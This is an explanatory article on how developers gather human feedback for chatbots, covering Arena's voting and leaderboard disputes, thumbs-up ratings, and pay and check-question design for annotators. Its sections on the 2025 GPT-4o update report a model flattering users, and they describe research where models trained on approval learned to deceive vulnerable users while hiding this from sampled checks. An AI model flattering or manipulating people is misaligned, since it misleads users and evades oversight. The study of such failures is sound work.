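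This method also needs a lot of data. The software uses each person's past votes to work out whether two people usually disagree, so each rater must have made at least ten ratings, according to the documentation. Each note also needs about ten ratings. At that rate, scoring 100,000 model responses would take a million ratings, from people who had each rated enough of the same responses for the software to compare them. OpenAssistant collected three reviews per message and struggled to get even those in smaller languages. Getting ratings for private conversations would be even harder, because strangers would have to read them.

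## Votes and ratings from people using a chatbot

People who ask a chatbot a question read the answer anyway, and they know better than a stranger what they wanted from it. Developers can therefore collect feedback cheaply by asking people to vote or leave a rating while they use the service. In return, users get an answer to a real question, often from a model that would normally cost money. But they get it whether or not they vote carefully, so it encourages them to use the service but does little to encourage good judgement.

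### How Arena collects votes

The best-known public example is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous language models (*How It Works*). After reading the answers, and continuing the conversation if they like, the visitor votes for the better one, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each language model a single score, and publishes the ranking as a leaderboard.

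Hiding the names stops people from voting based on a model's reputation. Visitors can also choose models by name and chat with them, but Arena leaves votes from those conversations out of the leaderboard.

Yupp, a rival service, paid users for similar votes. Arena's visitors instead get free access to the models and learn which one wrote which answer after they vote. Waiting to reveal the names gives people a reason to vote, but all four buttons reveal them, so a visitor who only wants to see the names can press one at random.

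On 29 June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. It had passed 3 million votes 14 months earlier. The June totals equal about 12 votes for every 100 conversations, although many of the conversations probably involved a single model, so users had nothing to compare.

Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million, or about $10 for each monthly user. It comes from AI Evaluations, a service that sells model developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers pay according to how much they use the service, so this income could fall if they test less. Voters get no share of the money, but some use far more than $10 worth of AI a year.

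### How the votes reach developers

Arena tells visitors that it shares some of their feedback with developers "to help them build better models for people like you". It removes identifying details from the conversations it shares.

Part of the data is public. Under a March 2024 policy, LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, planned to release 20% of the votes periodically, along with the prompts and answers. Since July 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company has released all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but it may include only a portion of the text. Votes without text are enough to check the ranking but not to train a reward model, which needs both answers as input.

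Developers can get more data from Arena than the public. A company that tests an unreleased model on the site privately receives the model's score and up to 20% of the votes. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company also sees every prompt Arena sends to the model. These prompts come without votes, but they show what Arena's users ask about.

The January 2026 press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* contains the clearest statement about paying customers. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that use Arena's evaluations to improve their models, but doesn't specify whether they train on individual votes. Votes can shape a product even if no reward model learns from them, for example when a developer builds ten versions of a model and releases the one that Arena's users like best.

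### Careless votes and close rankings

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much damage apathetic votes could do to the leaderboard. They took about 55,000 published votes on 64 models and assumed that the resulting ranking was correct. They then replaced some of the votes with random ones and followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
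|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models moved five places in the ranking. Llama-2-13b fell when 5% were random and rose when 10% were, which suggests that the random votes reshuffled models with nearly equal scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their scores were already fairly uncertain. A model with many votes and a clear lead would be much harder to move.

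Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are apathetic. Arena could look for voters whose choices seem random, but most people vote too rarely for this to work. In the public records from May 2023 to August 2024, about 492,000 voter identifiers account for 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four each.

Careful voters also disagree a lot. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, with no time limit. The students rated qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance level. A vote against the majority on such a question is therefore poor evidence of carelessness.

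The top of the leaderboard can be even more fragile than the middle. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores. Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes (0.003%) changed the leader.

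Both votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, the second-ranked model, one to the model ranked 43rd and the other to the model ranked 45th. Such upsets strongly affect Bradley-Terry scores. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, one careless vote against it cancels 19 expected wins.

Huang and colleagues searched for the two votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing two at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. The two leading models were also practically tied, so swapping them was a small change. Similarly, removing 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team in a comparable ranking of NBA basketball teams. The ranking from MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much harder to change. Replacing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. The better questions and judges probably helped, and a larger gap between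 the top two models would also help.

Rankings are also more fragile than training data. Two votes can decide which company can claim first place, but removing them would barely change a reward model trained on all 57,477 votes. Apathetic votes harm training more by slightly weakening every preference than by changing which model ranks first.

### Voters who became harder to please

Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters record that neither answer was good, which an ordinary preference pair can't show. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that what voters meant by this button changed over time.

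The study covered 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions that a company had promised to keep fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over the whole period, 17.1% of the votes on these pairs were "both are bad". The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

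Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, with no upward or downward trend. Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple rule. If a voter sees answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, and considers an answer acceptable only if its quality reaches a threshold $r$, then

$$\text{the vote is "both are bad" when } \max(q_A, q_B) < r.$$

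Suppose two answers have qualities of 6 and 5. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the first. If the voter's threshold rises to 7, they reject both but still think the first is better.

The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so harder questions, the main alternative explanation, are unlikely to account for all of it. It also persisted when the researchers allowed for changes to the website. Among identifiers active for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month, so it didn't come only from new voters replacing old ones. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some cover several people. The records contain no prompts or answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting flaws.

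The steady 66.5% is also mildly reassuring that apathetic voting wasn't increasing. If a growing proportion of people had been voting at random, the stronger model's share would have drifted towards 50%. It did fall during 2023, when there were few votes, but not in 2024. A constant proportion of votes could still have been apathetic.

Developers can safely combine choices between two answers from different months when training a model, but they should be wary of combining verdicts such as "good" and "bad". An answer that satisfied a voter in 2023 might have earned a "bad" from the same person in 2024, and a model trained on both verdicts would be learning from contradictory labels. Keeping some unchanged models on the site helps with this problem. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen and colleagues used the other models' pairs to estimate how much stricter voters had become each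 month. Subtracting that amount reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Defences against manipulation

A few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million can significantly change the top ranks, according to research that Huang and colleagues cite. Developers have a motive to manipulate votes because a high rank brings publicity and customers.

Arena uses Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA to block automated voting, limits how many votes can come from one network address in a day, and compares each user's votes with past patterns to find suspicious accounts. It also discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name, because the voter may have known which model was answering. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by researchers working with Arena's developers, reports that Arena was also adding a login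 and concludes that the defences together make manipulation substantially more expensive.

Arena knew of no actual attempts at manipulation at the time, although successful ones might have gone unnoticed. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past the bot checks, always choosing "tie" to avoid distorting the results.

Requiring a login also links a person's votes over months, even if their network address changes, which makes careless voters easier to find. It would also make it harder for people to misreport their preferences to steer a model's training. But logging in takes time and reduces visitors' privacy, and people who only wanted to ask one question may leave. The defences against bots also don't stop apathetic votes, which come from real people.

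### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also improve their position without false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of giving a few large companies an unfair advantage. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. It identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period. It found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could do this.

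Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, because luck affects every score. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the published margins of error, about 20 points either way. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from this error. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead over an equally good model would imply a 53% chance of beating it.

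Arena estimated the exaggeration at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and pointed out that the error shrinks as new votes arrive. It also objected to a simulation by Singh and colleagues that found much larger gains, because they had chosen how much the simulated versions varied. Arena is probably right that luck adds little to a score in the long run.

More votes don't remove real differences between versions, however. Arena considers this a benefit, since private tests help companies find their best models. But the version Arena's voters like best may not be the best in other respects. Meta had already tuned a version of Llama 4 for human preference and put it on the site, but released a different version. According to BetaKit, Arena said this "did not match what we expect from model providers" and changed its policy.

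Arena also denied that its policy was secret or favoured anyone. It said it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. It added that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. Willison found this unconvincing, because hiding the scores of rejected versions lets a company choose the most flattering one.

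In response to the dispute, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. It also said it would mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by limiting developers to, for example, three versions at a time and publishing every score.

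### Who gets Arena's data, and what it is worth

A company with many models on the site also collects more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the comparisons on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

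Arena understood the researchers to be claiming that open models made up 8.8% of its comparisons, and objected that the share was 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to 38.6%. Arena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often to give visitors better answers, and its policy from April 2026 still allows this. The scoring corrects for how often each model appears, but nothing corrects for the extra data that developers of frequently shown models receive.

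To measure how training on Arena data affects performance, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures with different amounts of it. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

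| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but didn't improve general knowledge. Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge isn't the same as its live site, so the experiment doesn't prove that a model's rank would rise as much. The objection is fair, though ArenaHard's results usually follow the leaderboard closely. The copies also learned by imitating text from Arena, so the gain may come more from the prompts and answers than from the votes.

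Training a model on Arena's prompts helps more because some of them recur. Arena says that about 70% of each month's prompts are new. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

Arena's prompts are diverse in language but narrower in subject. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Arena did not have to recruit speakers of those languages, as Aya did. But many of the users are software developers, and Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A model trained mainly on data from these users may do well on puzzles and programming but get little practice at explaining medieval poetry.

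### Thumbs-up ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Most chatbot users never visit a site like Arena. They see one answer at a time, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons underneath. Ratings from these buttons reflect the product's real users and uses, but the raters have no second answer to compare and know which company made the model.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified an additional reward signal, based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as one of the causes.

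OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse, but it didn't claim that they were the only cause.

Ratings can teach a model to flatter its users. In an invented example, a thousand people ask a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. If the answer points out the flaw, 900 of them leave no rating, 60 give a thumbs-up and 40 a thumbs-down, so 60% of the ratings are positive. If the answer praises the plan, 900 again leave no rating, but 90 give a thumbs-up and 10 a thumbs-down, so 90% are positive. A model trained to get good ratings would learn to praise the plan. Everyone may have rated honestly,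 because the flattered users don't yet know that the plan will fail. The ratings also leave out the 900 people who stayed silent, even if most of them would have preferred the warning.

OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Such a trial has the same weakness as the ratings, because it measures whether people are pleased with an answer soon after reading it. None of the tests that could block a release checked specifically for flattery.

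Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned of a more serious version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, a model could learn to recognise them and behave well with everyone else, so checking a random sample of its conversations might not reveal the problem. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out harmful answers helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

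The users in these experiments were role-playing language models, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them vulnerable. The results are good evidence that training a model on user approval can teach it to manipulate people, but they don't show how often this would happen with real users. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough that the public noticed it within days, but manipulation aimed at a few people would be much harder to spot.

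### Who leaves a rating, and why

Users get almost nothing for clicking thumbs-up. They don't learn a model's name or earn points, and any improvement to the product comes later and benefits everyone, including people who never rate. Ratings therefore probably come disproportionately from people who are unusually pleased, annoyed or public-spirited.

In a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, Frik and colleagues studied how companies ask for ratings and how people respond. They inspected 40 products with AI features and found that 32 collected feedback from users. They then asked 24 eBay staff to evaluate the feedback tools of a dozen products, and interviewed 13 eBay users who were trying a prototype.

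Some users immediately saw that their feedback could help fix problems or train the model. Others saw the value but doubted that anyone would read it. They were more confident that the company would act on their feedback if the tool seemed designed for AI or showed a thank-you message. Many existing tools rarely thanked people, and they typically asked for feedback to "help improve the model", which sounds more like a benefit to the company than to the user.

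The design also affects which opinions a company hears. Nearly all the products asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback or for as much detail about it. Some collected both kinds on their websites but only negative feedback in their phone apps. A developer who compared the two could conclude that the model worked worse on phones when only the feedback form differed.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can be ambiguous. Some users thought they were rating the answer they had just received, and others thought they were rating the whole feature. When the researchers described a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some users looked for a way to report it instead of using the thumbs, which they saw as only a vote. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore miss some of the most important failures.

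Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which users mostly preferred to stars or a text link, and letting users add optional details. In their prototype, a user who pressed thumbs-down could pick from a short list of problems, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, and describe the problem in their own words. The researchers also advise against labelling the buttons "Like" and "Dislike", because those labels could lead people to focus on whether an answer pleased them and overlook other faults.

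These details would make the ratings much more useful for training. A plain thumbs-down could mean that an answer was wrong, rude, too long or unwelcome, but a reward model receives the same signal in each case. If the user marks the answer as inaccurate, the developer can check the facts before training on the rating. But this would only partly have prevented the flattering version of GPT-4o, since people don't report errors they haven't noticed, especially in answers that praise them.

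The study is limited as evidence about who leaves ratings. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how many people do. The participants were aged 36 to 70, and five of them used eBay's AI features less than once a year. Each received $50 to react to an imaginary problem, so they had more time and more reason to fill in a form than someone selling something on eBay. Several said they probably wouldn't bother with some options, such as attaching a screenshot.

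Users also need to know what happens to their ratings, because this affects how they should rate. Most of the products didn't indicate whether a rating would change the model for everyone or only adjust it to that user's tastes. Someone who likes very short answers might reasonably give a thumbs-down to a long one if the rating affects only their own account, but hesitate if it would shorten everyone else's answers.

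## Pay, bonuses and check questions

Chatbot users get their answers whether or not they rate them carefully. A company that hires annotators can make part of their pay depend on careful work, but it can't see how carefully they read. It has to base that part on something it can observe, such as their answers to check questions, which have known answers and are mixed in with the ordinary tasks. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, with the company as the principal and the annotator as the agent.

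### The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile

Suppose an annotator gets a fixed base payment for a batch of comparisons, plus a bonus $B$ for passing the check questions in it. Reading the whole batch carefully costs the annotator $c$, in time and effort valued in dollars. A careful annotator passes with probability $p_H$ and a careless one with probability $p_L$. Care is worthwhile if

$$B\,p_H - c \ge B\,p_L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad B \ge \frac{c}{p_H - p_L}$$

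The annotator gets the base payment either way, so in this simple model it affects who takes the job but not how carefully they work.

Suppose a careful annotator answers each check question correctly 95% of the time and a careless one 60%. If the bonus requires five correct answers out of five, the careful annotator earns it with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ and the careless one with probability $0.60^5 \approx 0.08$. If care costs the annotator $2, the bonus must be at least $2.87 to make care worthwhile.

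The careful annotator collects $2.22 on average, slightly more than the care cost. But they miss the bonus 23% of the time despite doing nothing wrong. Most people dislike that risk, so the company would probably have to pay somewhat more to keep careful annotators.

Adding questions can help or hurt, depending on the pass mark:

| Check questions | Correct answers needed | Careful annotator passes | Careless annotator passes | Smallest bonus |
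|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 60% | $5.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 77% | 8% | $2.87 |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 1% | $3.37 |
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 5% | $2.31 |
| 20 | 20 | 36% | under 0.1% | $5.58 |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 0.4% | $2.17 |

If the company insists on a perfect score, five questions is the best number in this example. Any more would mostly catch careful people's occasional slips. Allowing one or two mistakes solves this problem, and the bonus falls towards the $2 that care costs.

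Lowering the pass mark further creates a different problem, because annotators can then gain by guessing on part of the batch. With a pass mark of 17 out of 20, a bonus of $2.07 is enough to make reading every item carefully better than guessing them all. But someone who reads nine items in ten carefully and guesses the rest saves 20 cents of effort and loses only about 14 cents in expected bonus.

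The calculations also assume that annotators can't recognise the check questions. If they can, they only need to read those, and no bonus will make them read anything else. If a careless annotator spots only half of the check questions and answers those carefully, their chance of getting all five right rises from 8% to 28%, and the smallest sufficient bonus rises from $2.87 to $4.05.

### Bonuses for passing and pay for each correct answer

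A company gains less from adding check questions when annotators can adjust their effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares a company that must rely on check questions with an ideal one that can choose the annotator's level of care directly. If annotators never changed their behaviour, the uncertainty about who deserves the bonus would shrink exponentially as the company added questions. But once careful annotators are almost sure to pass, they can take less care until they are only just above the pass mark.

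Taking this into account, the researchers prove that the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the number of check questions. Going from 100 questions to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size.

A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), finds that paying annotators in proportion to their results works better. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions, which is the fastest rate any payment rule can achieve. With 400 questions, the shortfall would be a quarter of what it is with 100.

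In the 20-question example, care raises the expected number of correct answers from 12 to 19, so 29 cents for each correct answer is enough to cover the $2 cost. A careful annotator earns about $5.43 this way and a careless one $3.43, and the company can lower the base payment to compensate. Because each correct answer earns the same amount, annotators have no pass mark to aim for. A careful annotator's pay also depends less on luck, typically varying by about 28 cents from batch to batch, compared with 57 cents under the $2.17 bonus for 18 correct answers.

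These rates apply when there are many questions and annotators know their chances and weigh them correctly. A bonus with a pass mark is also easier to explain. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that it gives the company firmer control over the minimum level of care, which could matter more than a small saving.

### An experiment with 90 annotators

The theory suggests that check questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the other tasks. Many preference pairs don't have nearly certain answers, because careful people disagree about them. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore use an existing reward model to find pairs in which it strongly favours one response. In most of the six preference datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The researchers suggest that experts then check the selection,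 and they recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions because annotators can exploit a small set more easily.

To test the second rule, they recruited 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. Each annotator read nine pairs of responses and chose the safer response in each. Two of the pairs were check questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment.

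For 45 of the annotators, the check questions looked like the other pairs. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the item as an attention check and said which response to select for the bonus. The researchers then measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs:

| Type of check question | Annotators who passed | Annotators who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked like the other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
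| Openly labelled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of check question identified a more accurate group. The realistic ones appeared to separate people better, but the gap in accuracy between the groups was only four points wider. With 45 people in each condition and seven pairs each, chance alone would typically move that difference by about five points.

A careful annotator can also fail an openly labelled question by overlooking its instruction. In one such question, the instruction was to select a response with advice on hurting an ex-partner through social media, when the other response advised against it. Someone who overlooked this and judged the pair on safety would have chosen the other response and failed.

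The experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because the researchers offered it to everyone. A third group with the same total pay and no bonus would have tested this. The seven remaining pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results don't show how well check questions predict care on pairs that are harder to judge.

Annotators who failed the realistic check questions still got 81.1% of the other pairs right. If fully careful reading gives 92.2% accuracy and guessing gives 50%, they read about three-quarters of those pairs carefully. A company that discarded all their work would lose many good judgements. It would do better to give their votes less weight or collect more votes on the same pairs.

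### Expert reviews and repeated questions

For pairs without a clear answer, a company could have an expert judge a sample of the pairs each annotator labeled and count how often the expert and annotator agree. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares this with self-consistency monitoring, where annotators see some pairs twice and the company counts how often they make the same choice.

The paper assumes that an annotator reads a share $\eta$ of the pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The probabilities of agreement are then

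$$P(\text{agrees with expert}) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{repeats own choice}) = \frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

The number $\bar{c}$ is high when the pairs have clear winners and the expert shares the annotators' preferences. The number $\delta$ is twice the rate at which careful annotators change their minds.

Suppose careful annotators split 80–20 on every pair, the expert has the same 80% chance of choosing the more popular response, and careful annotators reverse 5% of their choices. Then $\bar{c}$ is 0.36 and $\delta$ is 0.1, which gives the following rates:

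| Share of pairs read carefully | Agrees with expert | Repeats own choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68% | 95% |
| 80% | 64% | 86% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

An expert reviewing 100 pairs would struggle to tell full care from 80% care, because the rates differ by only four points and the typical error is about five. With repeated questions, the gap is nine points. Near 80% care, each repeated pair provides about twelve times as much statistical information about the annotator's effort as each expert review.

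Real preference data can be just as ambiguous. On three of the paper's four datasets, it took 100 to 500 reviewed pairs to bring the error rates down to a reasonable level. Even that assumes a best case, where the reviewer knows exactly how likely careful annotators are to choose each response. For an annotator who completes 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to redo up to half the work, and the company would also need a way to check the expert.

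Repeated questions are cheaper, but they can't detect consistent carelessness. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either one will make the same choice every time, as will one who remembers the pair or carefully applies the wrong definition of "helpful". The method's advantage depends on careless annotators choosing at random.

A company could combine the methods. Check questions would catch people who use a simple rule, such as judging by length, as long as the rule gives the wrong answer on some of the questions. Repeated pairs would help find people who guess on close calls. When no correct answer exists, the company could base annotators' pay on how their answers compare with other people's.

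### Does higher pay improve the work?

Paying more for each task doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to put traffic camera images in chronological order. Workers who earned more per task completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought the work was worth more, so a higher rate may not have felt more generous.

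This fits the bonus formula. If the company pays the same amount for right and wrong answers, a higher rate gives people a reason to do more tasks but no direct reason to do them carefully.

How pay was calculated did make a difference. In a second experiment with word puzzles, Mason and Watts found that paying for each completed puzzle produced better work at a lower cost than paying for each word. Language model developers could similarly pay for each fully reviewed conversation instead of each click.

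*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk that tested bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved work on some tasks, including proofreading, but not others. The researchers concluded that bonuses work only on "effort-responsive" tasks, which people can do better by trying harder. The bonus also had to be large enough for workers to notice, while the exact pass mark for earning it mattered less.

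Extra effort improves some preference judgements much more than others. An annotator who checks a date or runs code will find errors that a quick reader misses. But spending twenty more minutes on two similar poems may not make the annotator's choice any more accurate. In the five-question example, if careful annotators got 65% of the answers right instead of 95%, the smallest bonus would rise from $2.87 to about $52. For tasks where extra effort adds little accuracy, the company would be better off collecting more votes.

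Ho and colleagues also found that workers on a flat rate expected the employer to reject very poor work, so even flat pay depended partly on performance. The base payment can therefore matter. A highly paid attorney, for example, has much more to lose from dismissal than someone earning $5 an hour. High pay can also improve the data by attracting people who know the subject, even if it doesn't make any individual work harder.

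### When pay might reduce motivation

Some researchers worry that payment can make people less willing to do careful work. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that AI developers rely too much on money and should design projects that people want to take part in. They point out that Wikipedia and Reddit have produced some of the most useful training data without paying contributors.

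Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. The researchers promised some of the children a reward, surprised others with one afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had expected one spent significantly less time drawing than the others. The drawings they had made for the reward had also received slightly lower quality ratings.

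Santy and colleagues offer two explanations. People may infer their own motives from what they do, so a child who draws for a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason. Rewards can also make an activity feel like an obligation. In labelling work, the researchers expect this to start a vicious circle in which people lose interest, companies respond with more incentives and tighter control, and annotators focus on finishing quickly.

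The drawing study's findings don't apply easily to most paid labelling. The children already liked drawing, while few people would compare thousands of chatbot answers for fun. Payment can't reduce someone's interest in a task much if they had little to begin with. The clearest effect was also on the children's behaviour after the rewards stopped, whereas annotators are normally paid for as long as the work continues.

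The comparison with Wikipedia has a similar problem, because Wikipedia's editors choose subjects that interest them, while annotators have to judge whatever the company sends. Better work on Wikipedia might therefore reflect who takes part and what they work on, even if pay does no harm. Santy and colleagues report no experiment of their own. They cite Mason and Watts among the sources for the common belief that higher pay improves quality, but that study found that higher pay led people to do more work but not more accurate work.

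The argument is stronger for volunteer projects. Most OpenAssistant volunteers who answered the project's survey enjoyed the tasks, so they had some motivation to lose. A project that introduced payments and then ran out of money could end up with fewer volunteers than it started with. Surprise rewards seem safer, because they didn't reduce the children's interest in drawing, and unexpected awards on Wikipedia kept more editors active. But contributors will start to expect rewards if the project gives them regularly.

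A volunteer project could test the effect of pay directly by paying a random half of its contributors for a month, then stopping. Experts who didn't know who had been paid would grade the work from before, during and after the payments. The results would show whether pay increased output, whether it changed accuracy, and how many people left when it ended.

Santy and colleagues suggest games as an alternative, because players contribute for enjoyment while the rules keep the data usable. They know of no game that has kept supplying machine learning data over the long term. Games also attract some groups more than others, so they could make the feedback less diverse.

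### Credits for votes and authorship for data

Yupp, the rival to Arena that paid for votes, rewarded its users with credits. It closed in 2026.

Its founders blamed weak demand, so the closure isn't evidence that paid votes were less accurate than unpaid ones. The credits could have improved the data or made it worse. They gave people a reason to vote when they otherwise wouldn't have, which might have brought in opinions from people who were neither delighted nor angry. But if a careless vote earned as much as a careful one, the credits also encouraged fast clicking. A useful comparison would have required offering payment to a random half of users and including some pairs with known answers.

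Contributors to INCLUDE-2.0 could choose between money and co-authorship of a research paper. The collection, described in *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages for testing language models. It isn't training feedback, but many feedback projects also struggle to find speakers of less common languages.

Pay for newly collected questions depended on how many a person supplied. The rate rose from $0.50 each for 300 to 500 questions to $0.70 each for 1,201 to 2,000. Contributors earned another $0.05 for each question they had to extract by hand, and a further 5% or 10% of the total depending on how many subjects they covered.

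The subject bonus is a simple way to reward diversity, but the rising rates created odd incentives. The higher rate applied to all of a person's questions, so the 501st question raised the basic payment from $250 to $300.60. A contributor with 490 good questions had a strong reason to add 11 more, even if they were poor. Native speakers reviewed every question, which should have caught many of the bad ones.

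Co-authorship gives people a different reason to be careful, because errors in the data could embarrass them, and it costs the project very little. But authorship is worth far more to a student or researcher than to a farmer or shopkeeper, so a project that offered nothing else would attract a narrower group of contributors. Letting people choose between authorship and money avoids this. Romanou and colleagues don't compare the quality of the questions from the two groups. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, since people who choose authorship probably differ in education and experience from people who choose money.

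### Annotators who give the work to AI

Check questions are useful only if annotators have to read the pairs themselves to pass, but someone who pastes every pair into a chatbot can often pass without reading them. If the chatbot is as accurate as a careful person, reading doesn't raise the chance of passing ($p_H - p_L = 0$), so no bonus for passing will make the annotator read.

Crowd workers began using language models to do their tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) gave workers on Mechanical Turk a summarising task and looked for signs that they had used a language model. They estimated that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the work, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a more recent survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using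 language models to answer open-ended questions.

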